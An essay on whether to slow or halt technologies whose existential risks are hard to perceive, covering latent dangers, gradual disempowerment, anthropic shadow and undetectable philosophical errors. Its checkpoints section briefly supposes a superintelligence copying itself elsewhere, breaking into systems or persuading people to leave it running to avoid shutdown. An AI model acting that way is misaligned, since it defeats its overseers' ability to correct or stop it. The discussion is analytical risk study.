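# Deciding whether to slow or halt a technology when its existential risk is hard to perceive

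## The decision and the terms it needs

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of the value humanity's future could have. The usual examples of technologies that pose such risks are nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence. A developer, a regulator or a government has to choose whether to let work on each of them proceed. When the danger is plain, they can estimate it, weigh it against the benefits and demand safeguards. An existential risk is hard to perceive when the people deciding are likely to miss or dismiss it even if it is real. The usual method then fails, because they are likely to decide without weighing the main reason to refuse the technology.

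Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that existential risks leave no second chance, so people have to foresee them rather than learn from a first accident. Aviation became safer because investigators studied crashes, but nobody would be left to study an extinction. Foresight fails when a risk is hard to perceive, however, so a decision-maker can't rely on simply resolving to look harder.

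### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. The reference entry *Existential risk* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, quotes his definition: a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that potential. He uses "humanity" broadly. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he does not mean to exclude animals, the environment, any successors to our species, or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos.

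In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. She specifies "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Even the premature end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a loss if successors with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling take our place. Greaves uses premature extinction as a benchmark, rather than as the whole definition, because other outcomes look about as bad, such as a war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support.

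Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity can no longer escape: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a world where civilisation survives but has little or no value. He calls the last an unrecoverable dystopia, and it is the one that people could live through without noticing.

A dystopia can be a world that most of its inhabitants want, unlike the dystopias of fiction, whose inhabitants know very well that something is wrong. Ord further divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them, according to the entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a world that some want and force on the rest. The entry takes its example of a world that most people want from Bostrom. Suppose people hand over more and more activity to AI agents or digital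 copies of human minds, and either consciousness cannot arise in a computer or competition eliminates it because unconscious systems take fewer resources to run. The result could be an advanced, busy society in which nobody experiences anything, though its members might still insist that their lives were worth living. Many theories make consciousness a condition of wellbeing, and on those theories nothing could go well or badly for anyone in such a society.

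According to the EA Forum entry, whether such a world is a catastrophe depends on one's moral theory. Someone who thinks that preventing suffering matters most might see no disaster in an unconscious society. A classical utilitarian, who wants the most total happiness, might see a disaster even in a world where everyone lives forever as today's most privileged people do, because far more happiness was possible. Two people can therefore agree on every observable fact about a society and still disagree about whether a catastrophe has already happened.

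There is reason to keep extinction and lasting loss of value separate in argument, even though the term "existential risk" covers both. A forum post, *Existential risk is badly named*, argues that the word "existential" suggests only threats to existence. It proposes speaking separately of "extinction risks" and "stagnation risks", because most ethical and empirical views would give priority to preventing extinction. Greaves is more cautious about the extent of that agreement, because on some person-affecting views, which tie how bad an outcome is to how bad it is for particular people, it is less clear that the absence of future generations is so terrible. But she adds that people who doubt the badness of extinction are still likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. A government that stops a technology to prevent extinction can probably count on wide support for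 its aim, if not for its estimate of the risk, while one that does so to prevent an unnoticed loss of value also has to defend a view about value.

### Three ways to miss a danger

"Hard to perceive" has three senses, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

A danger may be unknown to everyone. The physicists behind the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 overlooked a reaction in the bomb's fuel. No colleague knew about it either, so only more physics research would have helped.

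A danger may also be known to some people but not to those who decide. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped small depth charges as warning shots to make a Soviet submarine surface. As Ord tells it, the submarine, B-59, carried a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. Its captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines sent to Cuba, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to launch. But the commander of the flotilla happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused.

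Finally, a harm may be undetectable even after it is done. Bostrom's society without consciousness is the clearest case, because its output, science and members' own reports could all look excellent. A milder version of this problem affects any catastrophe that is bad because it is permanent. Greaves imagines someone assessing a global totalitarian takeover shortly after it happens. That person can see the takeover but cannot be certain that it will last, and so cannot be certain that it was an existential catastrophe.

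Decision-makers need not wait for certainty. Greaves notes that existential *risk* is forward-looking under any definition of catastrophe. If a certain type of takeover has a high chance of destroying most of the future's value, making such takeovers less likely reduces existential risk, even if a particular resulting dictatorship would have collapsed within a decade.

### Legible and illegible problems

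The Americans didn't know about the torpedo because it was kept secret, but the people in charge of a new technology more often miss a problem because it is obscure. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025), a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI risk, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it. He calls a problem illegible if it is obscure to them, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot. He drew the distinction to argue about which problems researchers should work on, and he treats legibility as a spectrum but uses two categories for simplicity.

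A problem can be legible to some audiences but not others. Dai followed the post with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of questions that he thinks may need explaining to AI researchers, funders, company leaders, policymakers and the public. Probability theory, decision theory and metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true) are near the top. Many items are philosophical, which fits the claim in *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (Dai, 2019) that directing humanity's future well requires solving many philosophical problems.

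Dai's definition includes a prediction that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a legible problem remains open, but that there is a high risk they will deploy one despite an illegible problem. The first half is open to doubt. A commenter on the list argues that companies will not adopt even a finished solution if understanding it is unprofitable, and that investors would press or replace a leader who wanted to slow down. According to another reply, no laboratory head wants to lose control of an AI that kills everyone, including the laboratory head. Both remarks seem right, but about different dangers. A better explanation helps leaders who don't understand a problem, but it doesn't stop those who understand it and go ahead anyway. The word "illegible" is best kept for cases where leaders don't understand the problem.

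### Slowdown, pause and halt

A slowdown reduces the pace of development. A pause stops development for a time, and a halt stops it with no planned restart. People often cite the precautionary principle to support all three. It is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proven a danger.

The choice among a slowdown, a pause and a halt matters more than usual when nobody can see the danger. A slowdown only delays the technology and its hidden flaw, so it does good only if somebody uses the extra time to find the flaw or prepare for it. A pause needs a condition for ending it. In the discussion of his list, Dai suggests a demanding one for AI. He would rather return to the problem when humans are much smarter on average and understand far better what makes philosophical reasoning go right. That condition implies a long pause. If the condition were instead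 proof that no unseen danger remains, the pause would in effect be a halt, because nobody can ever supply that proof.

### Does a hidden danger favour delay?

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what to do with them.

Dai thinks that hidden danger strengthens the case for delay. He wants leaders to realise that there are probably important safety problems that neither they nor their advisers can recognise. If so, it is very risky to base decisions about developing or deploying AI only on whether the recognisable problems have solutions. He calls pausing or stopping AI "plan A". A leader can accept his argument without understanding any particular hidden problem. Ord's point about second chances also strengthens the case, since a society that deploys too early may be unable to correct the mistake.

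One reply is that this gives a decision-maker nothing to use. Every technology might conceal some danger, and a regulator who stopped each one on that ground would approve nothing. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* goes further, arguing that the longer a problem circulates without a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, the more likely it is that leaving it unsolved won't cause one. This is a fair inference if people have been trying to find such a story. If hardly anyone has looked, its absence is weak evidence, so the commenter proposes recording how much time people have spent trying. The commenter adds that the best evidence for Dai's side would be a problem that first seemed esoteric and later acquired a compelling catastrophe story.

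Another reply is that unseen danger supports either choice equally. In an everyday example from Greaves, helping a stranger across the road changes, through a chain of small effects, which people will later exist, and one of them might bring about a permanent dictatorship a century on. That is no reason not to help, because not helping could lead to the same disaster just as unpredictably. Greaves is making a point about definitions and does not apply it to technology policy, but it extends easily, since stopping a technology could end in some unimaginable catastrophe just as letting it proceed could.

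Stopping could also conceivably do harm, because a country that stops inventing may never get a technology that would protect it. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be a technology that destroys the civilisation that draws it. This comparison makes fewer draws look safer. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that it treats the draws as independent, so that no invention can make a later one less dangerous. Bostrom himself does allow for protective technologies. In his scenario of easily made nuclear weapons, the period of vulnerability ends once some further technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage.

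Much of this disagreement depends on whether we have as much reason to expect unforeseen harm from one choice as from the other. With the stranger at the kerb, the reasons are equal or nearly so, because nobody has grounds to expect dictatorship from one act and not from the other. The same is largely true of an argument for delay that rests only on "something unforeseen might go wrong". The reasons no longer cancel out when somebody can describe a type of problem, explain why leaders would overlook it, and show that deployment makes it worse or permanent, even though the danger may still be invisible to those who decide. The essay on Bostrom's urn also supports this point, perhaps despite its overall argument, because it criticizes the model for assuming that nobody knows anything about a technology's risks before its invention, when people usually know something.

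Decision-makers must take several steps to work out how much they know and whether it is enough to justify stopping. They must first ask why a danger might go unseen, then look for philosophical mistakes that could ruin the future, since observation alone will not reveal them. Next, they must estimate the risk, allowing for errors in the analysis, and compare it with past warnings about technologies, including the false alarms. They must then choose a rule for acting on a risk nobody can measure, decide when to pause and for how long, and make hidden problems clear, which AI may or may not be able to help with. Finally, they must set the conditions for stopping and restarting.

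## Ask why a danger might go unseen

Four explanations of why the people in charge might miss a danger recur in writing on existential risk, and each suggests a question that a developer or regulator can ask about a particular technology:

- Does the work create conditions that nobody has produced before, so that an unknown property of nature could matter?
- Could many tolerable harms add up to a loss that people cannot reverse?
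- Will a mistake cost people other than the developer and its customers, or cost anybody anything only years later?
- Does confidence in the technology rest mainly on the fact that nothing terrible has happened yet?

A philosophical error, such as a mistake about which beings are conscious, can also hide a danger, but finding one takes different methods.

### Dangers latent in nature

The designers of Castle Bravo expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They expected one isotope of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, to add to the explosion and another, lithium-7, to stay inert. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) explains that the lithium-7 instead turned into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuels fusion, far faster than expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed many, though the number of deaths is disputed.

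Nielsen describes such dangers as latent in nature. The reaction was always possible, and the designers triggered it before they understood it. They were skilled, but they could only calculate the effects of reactions they thought mattered. Physicists had answered a larger question correctly a few years earlier, when they concluded that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

Experts can also fail to see that a dangerous technology is possible. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. To someone who knows only chemical explosives, it seems absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough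 to carry, could destroy a city when they come together.

The hypothesis in Nielsen's title comes from a 2019 paper by Bostrom. It holds that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone forbids, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

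Most discussion of the hypothesis concerns those few people and what they might do with a cheap weapon. But Bostrom also describes a "Type-0" vulnerability, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and developing it will, by default, devastate civilisation by accident. Castle Bravo was an accident of this type on a scale the world could survive.

Nielsen imagines a planet where the danger of fire would be hard to see. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, so its inhabitants may never have seen one. Its sand is made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in inert magnesium oxide. A little oxygen and an intense spark would set the grains alight. Burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide, which would release more oxygen, and the fire would spread across the sands. The inhabitants would find the idea of such a fire ridiculous until they understood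 the chemistry, and by then any of them could start one.

The example of the planet shows that a civilisation could live next to a simple means of destroying itself without suspecting it, but not that ours does. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen adds that the answer depends on more than physics. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is immune, and a missile is less dangerous if somebody has built a good shield.

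Before the Castle Bravo test, the sign of a latent danger was the assumption that a large part of the fuel would do nothing. A reviewer can list everything a safety estimate treats as inert, negligible or irrelevant, and ask whether anyone has tested each item under the new conditions. Any large gap between a prediction and a result is also a warning, even if the gap is harmless, because it means the model has left something out.

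Sceptics usually want someone to describe how the catastrophe would happen, which is a fair demand for most dangers. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives three reasons why it is hard to meet for superintelligence. If people can describe a route to disaster in detail, they could find it without a superintelligence. If the argument for the danger is strong enough, people will probably act on it and avert the disaster. And those who can think of a workable route have good reason not to publish it.

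This weakens the inference by a commenter on Dai's list that a problem without a clear account of how it would lead to catastrophe probably won't cause one. But it isn't evidence that the danger exists, because the same three reasons would apply even if superintelligence were perfectly safe, except that nobody would need to keep a few details quiet.

### Harms that accumulate slowly

Ord takes an existential catastrophe to be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger may be as modest as a financial shock that a healthy society would absorb, but that could bring down one whose markets, elections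 and public trust had all deteriorated. If catastrophe can happen this way, decision-makers can't concentrate only on preventing a single terrible event.

Kasirzadeh compares this to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water. People may know about all the disruptions, including manipulation, disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks. They miss the danger because they classify these as "social risks", which they assume are limited and recoverable, and leave existential risk to specialists who are watching for something else.

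*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss that might be even harder to notice, because it could look like progress. Its starting point is that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and a company needs workers and customers with wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to see how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever lived without it.

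AI could remove the dependence without any system rebelling or any sudden jump in ability. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that moves faster by letting AI decide. Investors favour companies that can copy their workers at the price of computing power. Young people and employers see which skills AI will soon replace and stop investing in them, which makes replacement more attractive. Eventually a state may draw most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits and have little reason to care what its citizens want.

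Kulveit and colleagues project a mild and a severe version of this. In the severe version, people struggle to afford land, energy and food in an economy that is rich by the usual measures. The mild version is more instructive for a regulator. People still receive income from investments, redistribution or a basic income, and may live better than before. But human labour's share of the economy falls towards zero, AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, and people lose the ability to direct resources to their own ends.

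A regulator who watches growth and living standards would therefore see nothing wrong. The warning sign has to measure how much institutions still need people, not how well people live. Labour's share of national income is a good candidate. It has stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, so a large and lasting fall would stand out. Another candidate is the share of public revenue that comes from ordinary people's earnings. Neither is conclusive, since labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition between firms.

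A measure also needs a threshold. Kasirzadeh says that setting one would require risk assessment, study of past trends, expert agreement and regular revision, and she leaves the task to others. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to act on the accumulative hypothesis, because without a threshold officials can always describe the latest change as small, usually correctly.

People might resist long before this point. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both underrate this possibility, because they model only the feedback that makes the risk worse and describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they believe is happening. A solvent bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money, and the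 expectation of powerful AI could likewise set off large conflicts before such AI exists. The future would then branch, reverse or jump instead of drifting.

He is right that we shouldn't assume either scenario will continue in a straight line. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they give a reason to expect it to fail. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Neither side settles whether that influence would outweigh a mass movement. Resistance also seems much more likely in the severe version, where people lose their livelihoods, than in the mild one, where the payments continue.

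### Costs that fall on others or arrive late

Jedlička's point about resistance depends on people being able to connect a harm with its source, which they often can. If a toaster electrocutes its owner or an airliner crashes, customers find out and go elsewhere. Nielsen calls the result market-supplied safety and thinks people underrate it. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he had a free hand. The man said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which is very slightly safer but which passengers hate. Nielsen takes this as evidence of how thoroughly the industry has already dealt with larger problems. The answer also shows a limit of market-supplied safety, since customers get only the safety they want.

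Some AI safety work fits the same pattern. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users soon taught it to produce racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen argues that this embarrassment helped push later developers to train their systems not to behave that way. Customers and governments prefer models that do what their users intend, so companies will pay for much of the research that makes models obedient.

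The incentive weakens when the harm takes a long time to appear, as with cigarettes and asbestos, or when it falls on third parties or on everyone, as with air pollution. Nielsen says the problem then persists unless people create some way of providing safety outside the market. He expects much of the harm from superintelligence to have both features. It would stay hidden in the models for a long time, and it would come from many groups' combined progress, so nobody could trace it to one company.

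One existing example is Evo 2, a biological AI model that the Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained on roughly 128,000 genomes so that scientists could predict and design biological sequences. As a precaution, the institute left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed very badly when asked about human viruses. But the institute released the model openly, and its paper warns that further training may undo the precaution. Companies that develop gene therapies have a commercial reason to do that training, because they need harmless viruses that can enter human cells. Successful therapies would benefit patients and earn the companies a profit, but misuse of the same ability could harm anyone, and each company in the chain can say that someone else was responsible.

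One sign that a danger might go unseen is that developers can take credit for a technology's benefits without being held liable for its harms. Nielsen expects companies to claim the medical advances that come out of such models, but doubts that they will accept responsibility for the misuse. A regulator can ask who could trace a harm to its developer twenty years from now and make the developer pay. If nobody could, the developer's confidence and its customers' satisfaction are weak evidence of safety.

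A developer can sincerely want to survive and still accept a greater risk of extinction than the rest of humanity would choose, especially if it expects a competitor to go ahead anyway. Unlike pollution, extinction would kill the developer too, and as a commenter told Dai, no laboratory head wants to die. But a developer who holds back makes the whole sacrifice and receives only a tiny part of the benefit, which goes to everyone alive and everyone who might live later.

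Nielsen's favourite precedent for non-market safety is fire safety. As of 2014, Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on it, including on better materials, building codes and detection. He says they did not solve the problem of fire by making matches safe, and concludes that making AI models safe will not solve the problem of dangerous knowledge. The comparison works, but he takes it too far when he calls a powerful and stably aligned AI system an oxymoron. Safety matches prevent accidents, though nobody relies on them to stop arson. Well-behaved models could likewise prevent accidents, even if nobody should rely on them to stop deliberate misuse.

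### Reassurance from survivors

People estimate how often a disaster happens by counting past ones, but they can count only those that left someone to count them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes such disasters look rarer in the historical record than they are. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the part of history that no observer could find in their own past.

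Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and let Q be the chance that the catastrophe kills all observers. (The paper uses Q for the chance of survival, so its own example looks reversed.) Suppose that P is 0.5 and Q is 0.9, and imagine 1,000 planets. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them and kills everyone on 450. Observers remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of those have a catastrophe in their past. The survivors therefore see a rate of 50 in 550, or about 0.09, when the true rate is 0.5. The general formula for the rate that survivors see is

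(1 − Q)P / (1 − QP)

The numerator is the chance that a catastrophe happens and the observers survive it, and the denominator is the chance that they survive the period, whether or not a catastrophe happens. As Q approaches 1, the true rate becomes an ever larger multiple of the rate survivors see. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to events that would certainly cause human extinction.

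Most of their examples are natural. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the traces, so they argue that the absence of such traces does not show that these strikes are rare. They also apply the criticism to technology, faulting a well-known argument by the physicists Hut and Rees about whether high-energy experiments could destabilise empty space.

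Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula's arithmetic but rejects the inference that the observed record understates the rate of catastrophe. The formula describes what people would see given that they have survived, but their survival is also evidence for a low rate. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out over a long record, so the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

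Using the numbers from the 1,000 planets, suppose that observers look back on ten periods and find one catastrophe. They know that Q is 0.9 and wonder whether P is 0.5 or 0.09.

| | If P is 0.5 | If P is 0.09 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all ten periods | 0.25% | 43% | the low rate, by about 170 to 1 |
| Chance that survivors see exactly one catastrophe | 39% | 9% | the high rate, by about 4 to 1 |
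| Both together | 0.10% | 3.9% | the low rate, by about 40 to 1 |

Someone who worries about the anthropic shadow is looking at the second row and forgetting the first.

In Thomas's analogy, a man tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is fair, and his dog sometimes barks when it sees heads. This time the dog never barks. If the man has counted the heads himself, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Likewise, once people know how many catastrophes there have been, they learn nothing more about P from the fact that none was fatal. In the equations of Ćirković and colleagues, too, the chance that none of the past catastrophes was fatal is a separate factor that doesn't depend on how common catastrophes are.

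Thomas argues that the shadow seems convincing because of a misleading comparison with a fishing net. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only large fish is no evidence of how many small ones are in the pond. The comparison misleads because the size of the holes doesn't depend on what the pond contains, whereas whether observers are still around after a long time does depend on how often catastrophes happen.

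The remaining dispute is over whether people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way. Tegmark and Bostrom argued in 2005 that observers will always find that they have been lucky, however dangerous their surroundings are, and so can learn little from their luck. Thomas replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had other evidence. A forum post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, reaches a similar result from the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. In its example, the chance of avoiding nuclear extinction is 1 per cent in a dangerous Cold War and 90 per cent in a safer one. If the two were equally likely to begin with, being alive afterwards cuts the probability of the dangerous one to 1.1 per cent.

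Thomas seems to be right when there is a long record of a steady risk, but new technologies rarely have such a record. If nuclear weapons had carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction each year, humanity would have had about one chance in 5,000 of surviving the 81 years since Hiroshima, so our survival is strong evidence against a risk that large. At 0.5 per cent a year, however, the chance of surviving is about two in three, so our survival is only weak evidence against it. Yet even that risk, if it continued, would almost certainly lead to extinction within a thousand years.

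A long record can also be irrelevant. Nature's record is much better evidence about accidents of nature than about things people design on purpose. Some people argue that if a form of water that froze everything it touched, like the fictional ice-nine, were easy to make, it would have appeared by chance long ago and nobody would be here. Nielsen answers that water molecules can form so many arrangements that billions of years of random mixing have tried only a minute fraction of them, whereas a person who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous one.

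The sign of this fourth cause is a safety claim that amounts to "it has never happened". It helps to ask how many real trials support the claim, and whether the next trial will resemble them. It also helps to count near misses, since survivors can observe those. Nielsen knows of at least two occasions on which a single person prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange, one of them aboard the submarine B-59. These near misses make the absence of nuclear war much less reassuring.

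### Would people get a chance to stop?

Many people who doubt that AI could end humanity say that somebody would notice first. Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't see what was happening and turn the machines off, though he has since expressed more concern. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the checkpoints argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, gave it access to weapons of mass destruction and failed to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

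Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because it could foresee attempts to stop it. It might copy itself elsewhere, break into other systems, or persuade people to leave it running. The checkpoints could fail in this way without any of the four causes of unseen danger, if the superintelligence plans better than its overseers.

They find the earlier checkpoint, when people decide whether to build the technology, more promising. That checkpoint works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and will then cooperate to prevent it. The four causes undermine these conditions in different ways.

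Survivorship weakens the argument least, because it removes no checkpoints and hides no evidence that was previously available. It can make people careless, since they have passed every earlier checkpoint without harm, but reviewers can correct for that by counting near misses and real trials.

When harm falls on others or arrives late, the problem is mainly a failure to cooperate. People outside a company may see the danger while those inside have little reason to act. Swoboda and colleagues point to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation where one of them works, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. No leading laboratory joined. This is evidence of how developers respond to a warning, but they might respond differently to a serious accident. The developer's lack of incentive is no longer an obstacle if someone else controls the checkpoint, as a building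 inspector does for fire safety. Delay is harder to overcome, because an inspector can't act on a harm that nobody will detect for decades.

When a danger accumulates slowly, each of the many checkpoints along the way is easy to pass. An economy may not become fully automated on any particular day, so full automation may be hard to use as a stopping point, even if a supporter of the argument considers it an obvious one, as the AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would also lose their means of intervening along the way, since a strike achieves nothing when employers don't need the strikers. Early checkpoints could still work if somebody set the threshold in advance, before the people who gain from each further step began to push for it. Jedlička expects strong public resistance, which is a reason for hope if it comes while people still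 have power.

Latent danger is the cause that can defeat the argument completely. The Castle Bravo team had a checkpoint, since they could have called off the test, but they didn't know there was anything to decide. Scaling up in small steps can sometimes create a better checkpoint. A much smaller bomb with the same lithium mixture would probably have exploded with more force than its designers predicted, and they could have found out why before trying a large one. This only works if the danger grows with the size of the experiment. On Nielsen's magnesium planet, a small fire is as deadly as a large one, so the first successful experiment would kill everyone.

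## Look for philosophical mistakes that could cost the future

A philosophical error is a wrong answer to a question that observation alone does not settle, such as which beings are conscious or what makes a life go well. Societies have made such errors, and some later corrected them, usually after enormous suffering. An error becomes an existential risk when people use a technology to act on it everywhere and no one can undo the result afterwards, or no one wants to.

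Politicians have tried to make a moral mistake permanent without any new technology. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment granting it. Too few states ratified it. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might be wrong. Still, later generations could have overthrown a constitution they had come to hate. A decision would be much harder to reverse if it changed what people were able to object to, or led to human extinction.

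### A mistake that no test would reveal

Suppose engineers learn to upload people by scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy of it. The scan destroys the original, so whether uploading moves a person or kills them depends on whether the copy is conscious. The leading theory at the time is that consciousness consists of carrying out the right computation, whatever the computer is made of. Uploads don't age or fall ill, and they need no food or land, so people have good reasons to upload, and within a few decades everyone has done so.

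But the theory is false. Consciousness depends on something in living brains that the computers do not reproduce, so everyone has died. The uploads carry on as normal, like the busy but unconscious society that Bostrom described. If asked whether it is conscious, an upload answers yes, because it includes whatever process made the original person answer yes.

It would give the same answer if the theory were true, which is why the answer is no help. By Bayes' theorem,

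odds after the reports = odds before × P(reports if uploads are conscious) / P(reports if they are not)

Both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds do not change. A regulator who was 80 per cent confident in the theory before the first upload should still be 80 per cent confident after the billionth. The chance that the policy will kill everyone is still 20 per cent, however many customers seem happy.

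Proceeding slowly would not help either. A smaller version of the Castle Bravo bomb would probably have warned its designers, but an uploading trial with ten volunteers would look like a complete success whichever theory was true. People would also be unlikely to reverse the policy later, because the uploads would all report that uploading had worked.

The philosopher David Chalmers has defended the theory by imagining that surgeons replace someone's neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. The person would go on behaving normally, and Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience could fade while they sincerely described it as vivid. His argument is a reason to be more confident in the theory, but it depends on a judgement of plausibility that no experiment has confirmed. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post on philosophical difficulty hopes that science will eventually take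 over such questions, as it has taken over many that philosophers used to discuss. Brain research could narrow the options by finding which processes accompany experience in living people, but it would still leave open whether a computer's copy of those processes is enough to produce experience.

A reviewer can search for philosophical errors by asking, for each assumption behind a project, what anyone would observe if it were false. If they would observe nothing different, further trials provide no evidence about that assumption, and the safety case rests on a philosophical argument, even if the developer doesn't realize it.

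### Five routes to a good outcome

One undetectable mistake of this kind might be a freak. In Dai's view there are many. The premise of his argument is that a good long-term future requires people to get a lot of philosophical questions right, and that these questions are hard. He lists five ways in which things could still go well, assuming that nothing else goes wrong with AI:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into an AI.
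2. People solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it has gone right. They come to understand it as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into an AI.
3. An AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or uses simulated humans to do it.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years on the problems. This is the long reflection.
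5. AI systems are corrigible, meaning that they accept their users' control and correction. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs protect them and secure them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers.

Dai thought of the first three himself. Other people suggested the long reflection and corrigible AI, which made him slightly more optimistic. He gives a general reason for pessimism instead of refuting each route. He thinks something will probably go wrong, given commercial and political competition, the difficulty of coordinating, and what he calls human safety problems. By this he means roughly that people's values and judgement may fail in unfamiliar conditions, much as an AI's can outside its training. His replies to commenters and his other posts show more clearly where he expects each route to fail.

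Competition is an obstacle to answering every philosophical question in advance, since few companies would wait for philosophers to agree about consciousness. People could instead solve only metaphilosophy first and leave the other questions to an AI that can tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one. But metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Dai judges from similar fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, that solving it may take at least several decades.

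Learning from humans avoids the need for a theory, but then nobody can check the results. Dai points out that engineers can use machine learning aggressively in science because experiments reveal its mistakes, and philosophy has no equivalent of an experiment. An AI might therefore appear to help people while misleading them.

The longest dispute was about corrigible AI. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that it would probably "just work" if the people overseeing AI cared about these questions. Dai answered that companies compete to please their customers, so the customers would have to be careful too. If the overseers kept control instead, their tremendous power might corrupt them. Even an honest question from an AI might change the values of the person answering it. Shah agreed about the danger of power, but suggested that an overseer and an AI could work out together how values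 become corrupted before taking up any risky questions. Dai doubted that they could do this without solving the hard philosophy first. Shah remained optimistic, but eventually removed his remark from a newsletter he was writing because he had no good arguments for it.

Corrigible AI also needs six things to go right. The AIs must be corrigible, some users must care about philosophy, the AIs must keep those users safe, the AIs must get them their share, there must be enough of these users, and ignorance must not cause a disaster in the meantime. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all six would be only 26 per cent.

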